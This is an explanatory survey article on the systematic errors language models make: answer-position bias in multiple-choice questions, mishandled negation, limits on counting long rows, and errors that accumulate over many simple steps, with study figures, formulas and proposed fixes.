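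Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew in 41 open models on 12 tests. More accurate models changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Answers changed mostly on questions where the model had given its two leading options similar probabilities. The skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33) and followed each model's general leaning toward certain letters, so when more accurate models do change their answers, they may still lean heavily toward one letter.

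The distinction also matters for choosing a fix. One fix is to estimate how much extra probability a model gives each letter and divide it out. Another is to ask the question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, multiply each option's two probabilities and take the option with the largest product. The table shows the effect on models choosing among at least three options. The first column of figures is the gap between how often a model finds the correct answer at its best letter and at its worst.

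| Fix | Accuracy gap between letters | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | – |
| Divide out the letter preference | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Combine an order with its reverse | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

Used alone, the two fixes narrow the gap by similar amounts, but only combining orders makes answers change much less often. Some of that stability is of little use, because the share of questions that always get the same wrong answer rises more than accuracy does. The 2022 agreement score has the same weakness. Because a model can become steadier without becoming better, Ok and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy beside both factors.

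Both fixes need the model's probabilities for the letters, which a user who receives only text doesn't have. According to *GYROval*, neither telling the model that the order is random nor asking it to reason removes the bias, so such a user can only ask the question with the options in several orders and combine the answers.

Balancing the order of the options may not make the answers better. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models graded work on a five-point scale, with the scores listed in different orders. Balancing the orders improved agreement with human graders mainly for the models with the strongest position preference. It made no detectable difference in four of the 12 comparisons.

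Developers can also train a model to link each letter to the content of its option. Xue and colleagues added training examples that pair letters with the wrong contents and taught the model to give those pairs low probability. When all the correct answers were moved to one letter, the smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy changed by an average of 2.7 points, down from 7.7 without the added examples. The larger model's average change fell only from 3.8 to 3.0 points.

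### What has shrunk and where a preference survives

Plain binding failure, in which a model has a clear answer and writes another option's letter, has become rare in strong models on ordinary questions. Accuracy alone sets a limit on it. GPT-5 got 98.8% of the 1,037 law-school questions right in their original order, so wrong letters of every origin, ignorance included, came to 1.2%. (Choosing the wrong option after a correct calculation is a different problem, and a later section deals with it.)

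High accuracy can also hide position bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only on tests where a model scored between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the model is so often sure of its answer that a slight preference for one position rarely affects its choice. If this explanation is right, tests on which strong models score near 100% are poorly suited to detecting the bias.

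The bias toward certain positions returns when the options are hard to tell apart. With the exam questions hidden, Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 8%. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct option came first and 65% when it came last. In a larger run on the same exam, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered B 59% of the time, but Ovcharov found that GPT-5.6 spread its answers almost evenly. Hiding the question is artificial, but real tasks can also lack a clear answer.

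Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do in scenarios that have no agreed right answer, and shuffled the options each time. With five options, the models had only small preferences for particular positions, and each position got between 16.5% and 22.7% of the answers. With two options, to cooperate on arms control or not, Llama 4 Maverick picked whichever came second 65% of the time. Jensen and colleagues don't consider the position effects a major concern overall, which is fair for averages over shuffled orders, but that averaging doesn't protect someone who asks Llama only once.

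Models also favour certain answer positions when they write questions instead of answering them. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had 15 models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where each put the correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro favoured B and C, Llama-3.1-8B favoured A, and nearly all the models underused D. Removing the letters moved the correct answer toward the first position, so the letters had been counteracting a preference for position.

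In models with accessible internal states, a probe of those states could partly predict from the question alone where the model would place the correct answer, before it had written any options. Altering those states in a small Llama model moved up to about 22% of the correct answers from A to B. A simple instruction to balance the positions worked much better in strong models, bringing the bias of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner close to zero on two of three tasks, while smaller models still had trouble doing this.

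An uneven answer key can reward a model for favoring one letter. In the human-written Ukrainian exam, A was the correct answer to 29% of the questions that Ovcharov kept after filtering. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%, higher than most of the models that spread their guesses across the letters. Anyone who uses a model to write a test can avoid an uneven key by shuffling the options afterwards with ordinary software.

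## Ignoring or mishandling "not"

A negation slip is an answer that ignores a "not", "never" or "except", such as "Madrid" in reply to "What is not the capital of Spain?" On a yes-or-no question, a slip reverses the answer, so overlooking one word can do more harm than most bookkeeping errors.

### Why larger models once did worse

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate about models mishandling "not" to a 2020 paper by Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze, who found that the models of the time completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" the same way. In 2023, Truong and others tested GPT-3 and related models on six sets of negation questions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones or did worse, and only training to follow instructions helped, according to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*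 (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026).

Other researchers found in 2023 that accuracy could fall with size and then rise again. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, explain this U shape as the product of two abilities that grow at different rates. A model learns to answer the ordinary question first and learns to apply the "not" later. Suppose a question has two options, and call the chance that the model knows the ordinary answer a and the chance that it applies the negation n. If the two are independent, then

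accuracy on the negated question = a × n + (1 − a) × (1 − n).

The second term covers cases where a model makes both mistakes and so gets the right answer. A small model that guesses (a = 50%) and always ignores the "not" (n = 0) scores 50%. A larger one with a = 90% and n = 10% scores 18%, because it usually picks the answer that the question excludes. At a = 95% and n = 80%, the score rises to 77%.

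Zhou and colleagues saw a similar dip during the training of a single model. They tested saved copies of OLMo-2 from different points in training, and its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose and levelled off.

### What is not the capital of Spain?

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing question sets. Two sets contain factual questions, two require reasoning and two are about images. One prompt in each pair is an ordinary question, and the other adds "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

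They scored eight models on 52,743 of the pairs. If a model answered the ordinary question correctly, they checked whether its answer changed when the question was negated and, if so, whether the new answer was the right kind of thing, such as a city. GPT-5.6 Luna, itself one of the models tested, made these judgments. In a sample of another model's answers, it agreed with the majority of three people on 98% of the decisions about whether an answer had changed.

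| Model | Ordinary question right | Answer changed under negation | Original answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

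The figures for Llama and OLMo leave out the image questions. When models changed their answer, the new answer was of the right kind in 87% to 98% of cases, so they weren't just producing unrelated words.

The three Gemma models are the best evidence on size because they belong to one family. The share of answers that changed rose by almost 24 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. The rise wasn't uniform, since the middle model did worse than the smallest on one of the reasoning sets. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because each model is scored only on the questions it can answer, and the larger models can answer more.

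Averaged over the six open models, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation, though the strength of this pattern varied across models. A larger model can therefore handle negation better overall and still fail most often on the answers it is most confident in.

Models also have favourite answers to negated questions. For example, a model might name Paris whenever it is asked for a city that is not a given country's capital, which is wrong when the country is France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and question set that Yoon and colleagues could compare, models repeated the answer they were told to exclude more often when it was also their favourite.

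### How far to trust the 37% to 71%

The repetition rates may overstate how often models make this mistake in ordinary use. Yoon and colleagues describe how they ran the open models, but don't say whether Luna and Sonnet could reason before answering. A model that first writes "the capital is Madrid, so I need another city" might do far better than one that has to answer immediately. Also, neither Luna nor Sonnet is among the strongest models available in late 2026.

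The questions are also odd. Hardly anyone would ask "What is by no means the capital of India?", and someone who was messaged "What is not the capital of India?" might assume a typo and reply "New Delhi". Yoon and colleagues had Luna screen every negated question for grammar, clarity and meaning, which removed 17% of them, but told it to ignore whether the questions sounded natural. They don't report a human score on the questions.

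Some of the repeated answers may thus be responses to what the user probably meant. This could also explain the link with confidence, since a typing error is more plausible in a question about a famous fact. It doesn't explain why a model repeats an answer more often when that answer is the one it would most likely give anyway, so at least some of the repetitions are probably real errors.

Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models, most of them open, on short inferences about likelihood. In one, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the model has to say whether it is correct that he might be there. They then negated such questions in two ways, "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?" The two forms have the same literal meaning, but switching between them changed accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points. In conversation, though, "Is it not correct that he might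 be there?" invites a yes, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that such wording can push a model to agree.

Not all of the errors came from mishandling negation. Many models tended to answer yes or tended to answer no regardless of the question, even when it contained no negation. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance both on questions whose right answer was yes and on those whose right answer was no.

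### Negation in images

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o negate 7,379 questions about images, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two options, and the models had to reply immediately with a letter. The best of 20 models, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 92.2% on the ordinary questions and 72.7% on the negated ones. By the formula above, it applied the negation about 77% of the time. Scores fell by an average of 29.7 points across the models, and some model families showed weak signs of the U shape.

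People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions. Most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge, and the rest from faults in the questions, so the "not" itself gave them little trouble. Answer options also make a negated question more natural than an open one, because the asker clearly wants the option that would be wrong if the "not" were removed.

The models in that test are old, but newer ones still make this mistake. On Yoon and colleagues' two sets of image questions, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer 26% and 31% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 39% and 43%. Surprisingly, both did worse on the text questions, where Sonnet repeated its answer 45% of the time on average and Luna 58%. Many of the image questions ask for a colour, and it may be easier to think of another colour than to think of another person's father-in-law.

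### "No evidence of" in medical text

Medical records often contain negation in natural sentences. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, gave three models radiology reports and asked them to delete every passage that ruled out a finding, such as "No evidence of aortic dissection". They then checked whether words like "fracture" remained only where the report raised the possibility. They scored the models by F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when a model misses items or flags too many. With ten worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974, Gemma 4 scored 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.950. Much smaller models that the researchers had trained on thousands of hand-labelled reports scored slightly higher, at 0.982 to 0.985.

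These scores are far better than the capital-city results would suggest. This must be partly because the prompt told the models to look for negations and justify each deletion. A model that can evidently recognise a "no" when asked to find it may still overlook one during another task.

Models mishandle negation more often when the wording is complicated. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-4o-mini got only 31.6% of questions from clinical guidelines right when the correct answer was "no". One guideline stated that dry needling "provides no added benefit" for chronic neck pain, but the model answered that it did. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so this is weak evidence about current ones. In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, a Mistral model, also prompted without task-specific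 training, did poorly on negations in German emergency-medicine text, and a smaller model trained for the task did much better.

Other errors occur because the text is ambiguous. Many of the errors that *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* describes came from Japanese clinic notes such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative." The "negative" could apply to both symptoms or only to the nausea, and the researchers expect human experts would disagree about it too.

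A negation can also be lost before the text reaches a model. Many systems break a patient's notes into separate facts and pass the relevant ones to a model. If the system stores "chest pain" but not the words "patient denies", the model cannot recover the original meaning. In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) built a system that labels each fact as present, absent, possible, family history and so on, and tested it with 400 questions about 43 hospital patients.

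The labels alone didn't raise overall accuracy. When the system also used the type of question to choose which facts to retrieve, it beat ordinary document search by 8.8 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because software scored the answers by matching keywords against reference answers, many of which were wrong. Stinard audited 120 questions and found that 56% of the reference answers were defective. In eight items, the reference answer attributed a relative's disease to the patient. The study makes a good case that pipelines can drop words such as "denies" or "sister had", but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

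### "Should" and "should not"

People also ask models whether someone should do something, and a stable judgment shouldn't depend on the phrasing. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford his daughter's surgery and could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Disagreeing with the second statement counted as support for the robbery.

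By that count, four small open models supported the proposed actions 24% of the time when the wording was "should" and 77% of the time when it was "should not". The models disagreed with 77% of the "should not" proposals, which counts as support, but they also disagreed with 76% of the "should" proposals. They mostly answered "disagree" whatever the wording, so the 77% reflects a failure to take account of the "not" rather than support for actions such as robbery.

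Elkins and Chun found the same problem when two people coded 198 of the answers by hand. Of 102 answers originally counted as support, 39 did not genuinely support the action, and in 25 of those the model's written reasoning was against it. The small models' figure rose to 100% with a more complicated wording, that the man should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. But that wording changes much more than the "not", and the count was even less reliable for it.

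Larger commercial models were steadier. When the wording changed from "should" to "should not", support rose from 25% to 34% among US models and fell from 37% to 21% among Chinese models. Elkins and Chun also measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest rate of support across the wordings. This gap ranged from 18 points for GPT-5.1 to 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5 among the commercial models, and from 77 to 86 points for three of the four small open models. Across all 16 models, the gap was only weakly related to size.

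Reasoning seems to help some models. Grok 4.1's gap was 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, found that reasoning made some models more consistent but not others. The audit uses the same kind of count, so its figures probably overstate the instability too.

These results are about opinions on what other people should do. Elkins and Chun stress that they didn't test whether models obey prohibitions, so the 77% doesn't measure how often a model would ignore "do not delete this file".

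### Two explanations from inside the models

Zhou and colleagues studied six open models with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for two answers, one that fits the prompt with "not" and one that fits it without. The right answer scored higher on more than 90% of the prompts without "not" but on only 45% to 58% of those with it. Adding "not" shifted the scores toward the right answer in at least 95% of pairs, but often not by enough to change which answer scored higher.

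Looking mainly at Llama 3.1 8B, they worked out what happens to the "not":

1. In the early layers, attention carries it to the word that it negates.
2. Around layer 14, attention heads pass on a meaning for the whole phrase, so that "not gas" raises the scores of words like "solid". They also lower the scores of words related to "gas", though less often.
3. Later layers turn this into a suitable answer.
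4. Other attention heads in the middle-to-late layers follow a shortcut. They connect "amphibian" with "frog" whether or not there is a "not" between them, and so push the answer back toward "frog".

Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the shortcut. Yoon and colleagues found a weakness in how four open models, including a version of the same Llama, process negation itself. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" produces a similar signal at the end of the prompt whatever the question is about. When they subtracted that signal at a single layer, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases.

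The signal makes the attention heads that look up the answer attend less to "Spain", which weakens "Madrid". It also makes other heads attend more to "the capital of", so that the answer remains a city, and makes certain neurons raise the score of a favourite such as "Paris". None of these steps reliably checks whether the favourite is the answer the question excludes, so the model depends on having weakened "Madrid" enough.

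When the model succeeded, one attention head gave 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the ordinary question and 9% in the negated one. When the model failed, the share fell only from 38% to 17%.

Both teams therefore find that "not" affects a model's computation even when the model answers as if the word weren't there. They disagree about whether a competing shortcut overrides this effect or the effect is too weak to change the answer, and both could be right. "Not an amphibian" suggests other groups of animals, so a model can build a meaning for it, but "not the capital of Spain" has no natural opposite, so the model has to suppress one answer and find another.

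Neither explanation is complete. Yoon and colleagues expected the lookup to support the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes, but found no sign of this in any of the four models. Their idea that confident answers are harder to suppress therefore still rests on a correlation. There is also little evidence about how larger models, or models that reason first, process a "not". In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) traced negation to a few attention heads in the middle layers of that much older model. However, switching those heads off weakened the model's response to negation on their own sentences and slightly strengthened it on an outside test.

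### What the repairs achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested their explanation by disabling the late attention layers, so that these layers could no longer bring in information from earlier words. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, to between 64% and 69%, with little effect on ordinary prompts. But the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they tested on, which inflates the result. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so shortcuts in those layers can't be the only cause.

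Yoon and colleagues took 606 factual prompts on which Gemma 3 12B always wrongly repeated its original answer after "not" was added. Blocking the attention heads that look up the answer reduced repetition only to 94.9%. Doubling the changes that "not" causes in 256 selected neurons reduced it to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%.

They then turned this into a training method, called ALiT, which exaggerates the change that the "not" already causes:

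target scores = ordinary scores + β × (negated scores − ordinary scores).

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the ordinary question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. Both scores moved in the right direction, but "Madrid" still scores higher. ALiT increases β until "Paris" leads by 4 points, as much as "Madrid" did on the ordinary question. Here, a β of about 2.7 gives "Madrid" 4.7 and "Paris" 8.7. ALiT then trains the model toward those scores. A more confident original answer has a bigger lead, so it gets a bigger correction.

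The table compares ALiT with three standard methods. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on one set of factual questions and tested it on the other five. Variety is the share of answers that differ from the model's most common one.

| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Imitate a sample alternative | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
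| Penalise the original answer | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Prefer an alternative to the original | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Penalising the original answer stopped most of the repetition, but more than four in ten of the new answers were the wrong kind of thing. Training the model to imitate sample alternatives made it fall back on a few stock answers. When the answer to exclude was the model's top answer, this training reduced the share of answers that changed from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT avoided both problems and lowered the average score on four general tests by only 0.4 points.

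ALiT's success suggests that much of this error comes from training rather than a fixed limit of a 12-billion-parameter model. But Yoon and colleagues tested ALiT on the same artificial kind of question, so we don't yet know whether a model trained this way would also make fewer mistakes with "no evidence of" in a patient's notes.

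## Losing count and losing track over many simple steps

Counting a long row of identical marks and adding a long column of figures both consist of trivial steps, and the difficulty is in doing many of them without a mistake. Larger models and longer reasoning have greatly increased the length of the sums that models can do correctly, but they have improved counting much less.

### How far models can count

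To measure counting, Dai and Fan gave each model a row such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of a's as a single integer. They tried each length once, starting from 1, and accepted only exact answers. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length that best separates a stretch of mostly exact answers from a stretch of mostly wrong ones. This differs from the length at which a model makes its first error, since nearly every model made at least one error and then gave exact answers for longer rows.

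In every case where a limit could be established, the model lost count far short of the test's 3,000-item maximum. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. As the number of items grows, accuracy stays close to 100% for most of the way to the limit, then typically drops from above 80% to below 20% within a range about a tenth as wide as the capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, got about 80% of rows right at 313 items but only about 20% at 345.

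| Release year | Measurements | Median capacity | Median limit on text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 106 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 124 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

The 1.6-fold rise in the median is measured from a baseline of only four models. With 2024 as the starting point, the median doubled, but that is still small compared with the growth in how much text the models accept.

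Larger models can count further. With reasoning off, the Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27, 122 and 397 billion parameters had capacities of 35, 40, 51 and 72, so a model more than 40 times larger could count about twice as far. Newer generations of the same size showed no consistent gain. The 27-billion-parameter model had a capacity of 40 in Qwen3.5, 43 in Qwen3.6 and 38 in Qwen3.8.

Some of the leading models count less far than their predecessors. The table gives capacities without reasoning, from older to newer models.

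| OpenAI | Capacity | Anthropic | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | Claude Opus 4 | 580 |
| GPT-5.1 | 101 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | Claude Opus 5 | 179 |

Repeat runs of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so the small differences mean little, but the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is far too large to be noise. Dai and Fan don't explain the drop, but training for other purposes may disturb counting. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) compared versions of a small model, Tulu 2 13B, that differed only in which 60,000 examples they were further trained on. None of the examples were about counting, yet the training changed how well each version counted different kinds of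 item, with no common pattern.

The way the row is written also affects how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Still, the ranking of 16 models stayed much the same across 11 ways of writing the row, so capacity partly reflects the model itself.

### Why writing the count down helps so little

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning. The median change in capacity was zero, and for the middle half of the models the change ranged from a loss of three items to a gain of seven. Reasoning raised capacity by more than half in seven models and lowered it by more than a third in two. Sixteen models had run out of room to reason, and when Dai and Fan gave them four times as much, the median change across all 77 rose to one item.

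A person counting a long row can cross off each item, but a model can only write more text after the row. A note such as "seventeen so far" doesn't show which item was the seventeenth, so the model has to count from the start again to find the eighteenth.

Copying the row out with numbers ("1 a, 2 a, 3 a") doesn't solve the problem either. The numbering is easy, but the model has to stop at the right point, and nothing in the original row shows which item it has just copied.

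Dai and Fan read 697 pieces of reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 96 of them, the model's numbered list ran past the end of the row, and in another 125 it stopped at a round number. One model counted to 1,000, then wrote that this had been a simulation and that it still had to count the actual string.

In 434 of the 697, the final answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. This also happens with correct answers. One model stopped counting a 198-item row at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and was right. But the written reasoning isn't a full record of what a model computes, and some companies show only a summary of it.

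Reasoning does help models count items that can be told apart. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes a test in which models counted up to 20 targets scattered through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Models from several families did better with reasoning, especially when there were many targets, but their accuracy still fell when a long passage contained many targets. A model can list such targets one by one and then count the list.

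### What the wrong answers look like

When a count exceeds their capacity, models make errors that follow patterns rather than simply guessing at random. Many answers miss by one to five items. Others are round numbers that seem to be guesses, and some miss by a round amount, such as 50 or 100.

Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers past its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low. Dai and Fan suspected the model was miswriting a correct count, so they asked for the answer in English words and then as separate digits. It was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 wrong answers in words and 42 of 58 in digits. When they asked for only the last digit of the count, the model was right 233 times out of 240, in rows of up to 479 items. It had evidently kept track of the units but lost a hundred. Because this model reasons before answering, it may have lost the hundred in its reasoning.

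Such errors are hard to notice. If a model reports 197 when the correct total is 297, its answer looks just as plausible, even though it is off by 100 and not by the one or so that people tend to expect.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* showed that when a model miscounts a list of 3 to 15 items, the correct count can usually still be read from inside the model. Dai and Fan used longer rows, and once these exceeded a model's capacity, the six open models they tested, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, represented the count only roughly. As rows grew past that point, a signal in the early layers still rose, though usually more slowly than before, but by the last layer it fell.

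A model can therefore miscount a short list when it represents the correct number internally but fails to output it. For long rows, the researchers could no longer find the exact number anywhere in the model.

A model may not use a count that researchers can read from its internal states. When Dai and Fan edited that count at the last token before the answer, the answer didn't change. But when they replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a row of a different length, the smallest model they tested often continued from the other row's count. It gave exactly the expected answer in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. This suggests that models update the count as they read the row instead of working it out at the end.

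### Short lists and letters in words

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, from September 2026, also shows that different models miscount in different ways. Seven open models counted the same 1,300 lists:

- Qwen 2.5 32B tended to turn odd counts into even ones. It was right every time on one set of ten-item lists and only 5% of the time on lists of 11.
- Gemma 2 27B had a similar preference for even numbers.
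- OLMo 2 32B kept returning to a few mid-sized numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11.
- Llama 3.1 70B almost always counted too low when it was wrong.

A repair that works on one model may fail on another. Changing the output of one late layer corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma, which makes the same kind of mistake. When applied to all the lists in Qwen, however, the change corrected 84 answers and made 182 correct ones wrong.

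Language models have become much better at counting short lists since Qwen 2.5, which is old by the standards of late 2026. In that family, accuracy on lists of common words rose with size, from 58% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 86% for the 72-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models in the newer Qwen3.5 family could count lists of up to 20 items before testing whether they could find an item by its position. Counting accuracy was 78% with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. The lists and prompts differed from those used with Qwen 2.5, but a 9-billion-parameter model that made no mistakes on its lists is clearly an improvement on a 72-billion-parameter one that miscounted about a seventh of them.

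The kind of item being counted can also matter. Ríos-García and colleagues had four models from 2025 count lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and emojis. The gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest kinds of item was 41 percentage points for o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The smallest of these gaps may be due to chance, because six scores that each come from a modest number of lists will differ somewhat anyway. The gap for o3 is too large for that explanation. Giving o3 more reasoning effort didn't noticeably improve its accuracy.

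Letter counting became a well-known failure in 2024, when many models miscounted the r's in "strawberry". In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words without showing any working. GPT-4o made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the other models made one in more than half. The models usually identified which letters were present but made mistakes on the ones that occurred more than once.

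This failure is less common in larger models and in models that reason. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models could count all the characters in a word or a random string. Given four worked examples, Qwen3.5 got 69.8% right with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion.

Tokenization still causes some errors, because a model receives a chunk such as "berry" as one unit and must have learned how many letters it contains. Random strings, which break into shorter chunks, were usually at least as easy as English words of the same length. Without reasoning or examples, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell only to 75%. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so not all of this decline is due to tokenization.

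### The smallest problem a model gets wrong

An average score can hide a failure on a very small problem. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) therefore proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model solves every problem of a given kind. To find it, a researcher tests every problem of size 1, then of size 2, and so on until the model makes a mistake.

| Task | How Sato measures size | GPT-5.2's horizon | A mistake at the next size |
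|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | The larger number | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (it is 10,414) |
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | Length of the string | 4 | 11000 has an odd number |
| Are the brackets balanced? | Length of the string | 10 | Accepted a string of 11 brackets |
| How few colours does a graph need? | Number of points | 4 | Three, where two are enough |

The bracket mistake is especially stark, since a string with an odd number of brackets can't be balanced.

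The model had no tools, and the multiplication prompt told it to answer with only the integer. Reasoning didn't always help with the brackets. In January 2026, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's website often got a similar string wrong.

A horizon applies only to a particular prompt. Qwen 2.5 14B's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 across five ways of asking for a product. Sato's definition also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Dai and Fan report that the GPT-5 family doesn't accept the setting that would reduce randomness, so a second run on GPT-5.2 might stop at a different size.

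The horizon is a useful warning that a model's mistakes begin at a surprisingly small problem size, but average accuracy is a better guide to how many mistakes to expect. GPT-5.2's multiplication horizon of 126 means it got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, which is an excellent record for answers without working. A horizon of 4 on the odd-or-even task covers only 30 strings. Qwen 2.5's 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

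### Carrying a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a test of long, simple work that needs no knowledge or planning. The model is given a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total.

This total is easy to tie to the text, unlike the count of a row of a's, because each word marks a definite place in the conversation. The model can record the total after each word and continue from there.

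How long such a run can last depends on the accuracy of each step. Suppose each step is right with probability p, whatever happened before, and the model never corrects a mistake. The chance that H steps in a row are all right is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. If a user needs the whole run to succeed with probability s, the longest acceptable run satisfies

p^H = s.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

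H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. The table shows roughly what it comes to for two success rates.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no error | Steps with a 99% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete about ten times as many steps. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is barely visible on a test of single steps, but it raises the number of steps the model can do from 69 to 693. The right-hand column is the relevant one for someone who needs the result to be correct, and it shows that they can rely on only ten steps at 99.9% accuracy per step.

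In a second test, models received a long list of words all at once and had to return the sum. With reasoning, GPT-5 got at least 80% of the sums right on lists of up to 2,176 words. The limit was 432 words for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's to about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points goes with a fivefold difference in length. When models had to answer immediately, even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words.

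### Errors that breed errors

Real runs are often shorter than the formula predicts from first-step accuracy. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without reasoning and with one word per turn. All but the smallest got the first step right nearly every time, and larger models lasted many more turns. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of an unbroken run by the fifteenth turn. With a steady 99% accuracy per step, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until the sixty-ninth turn.

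Accuracy per step must therefore have fallen during the run. The growing conversation may have made the task harder, or the model's own mistakes may have led to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

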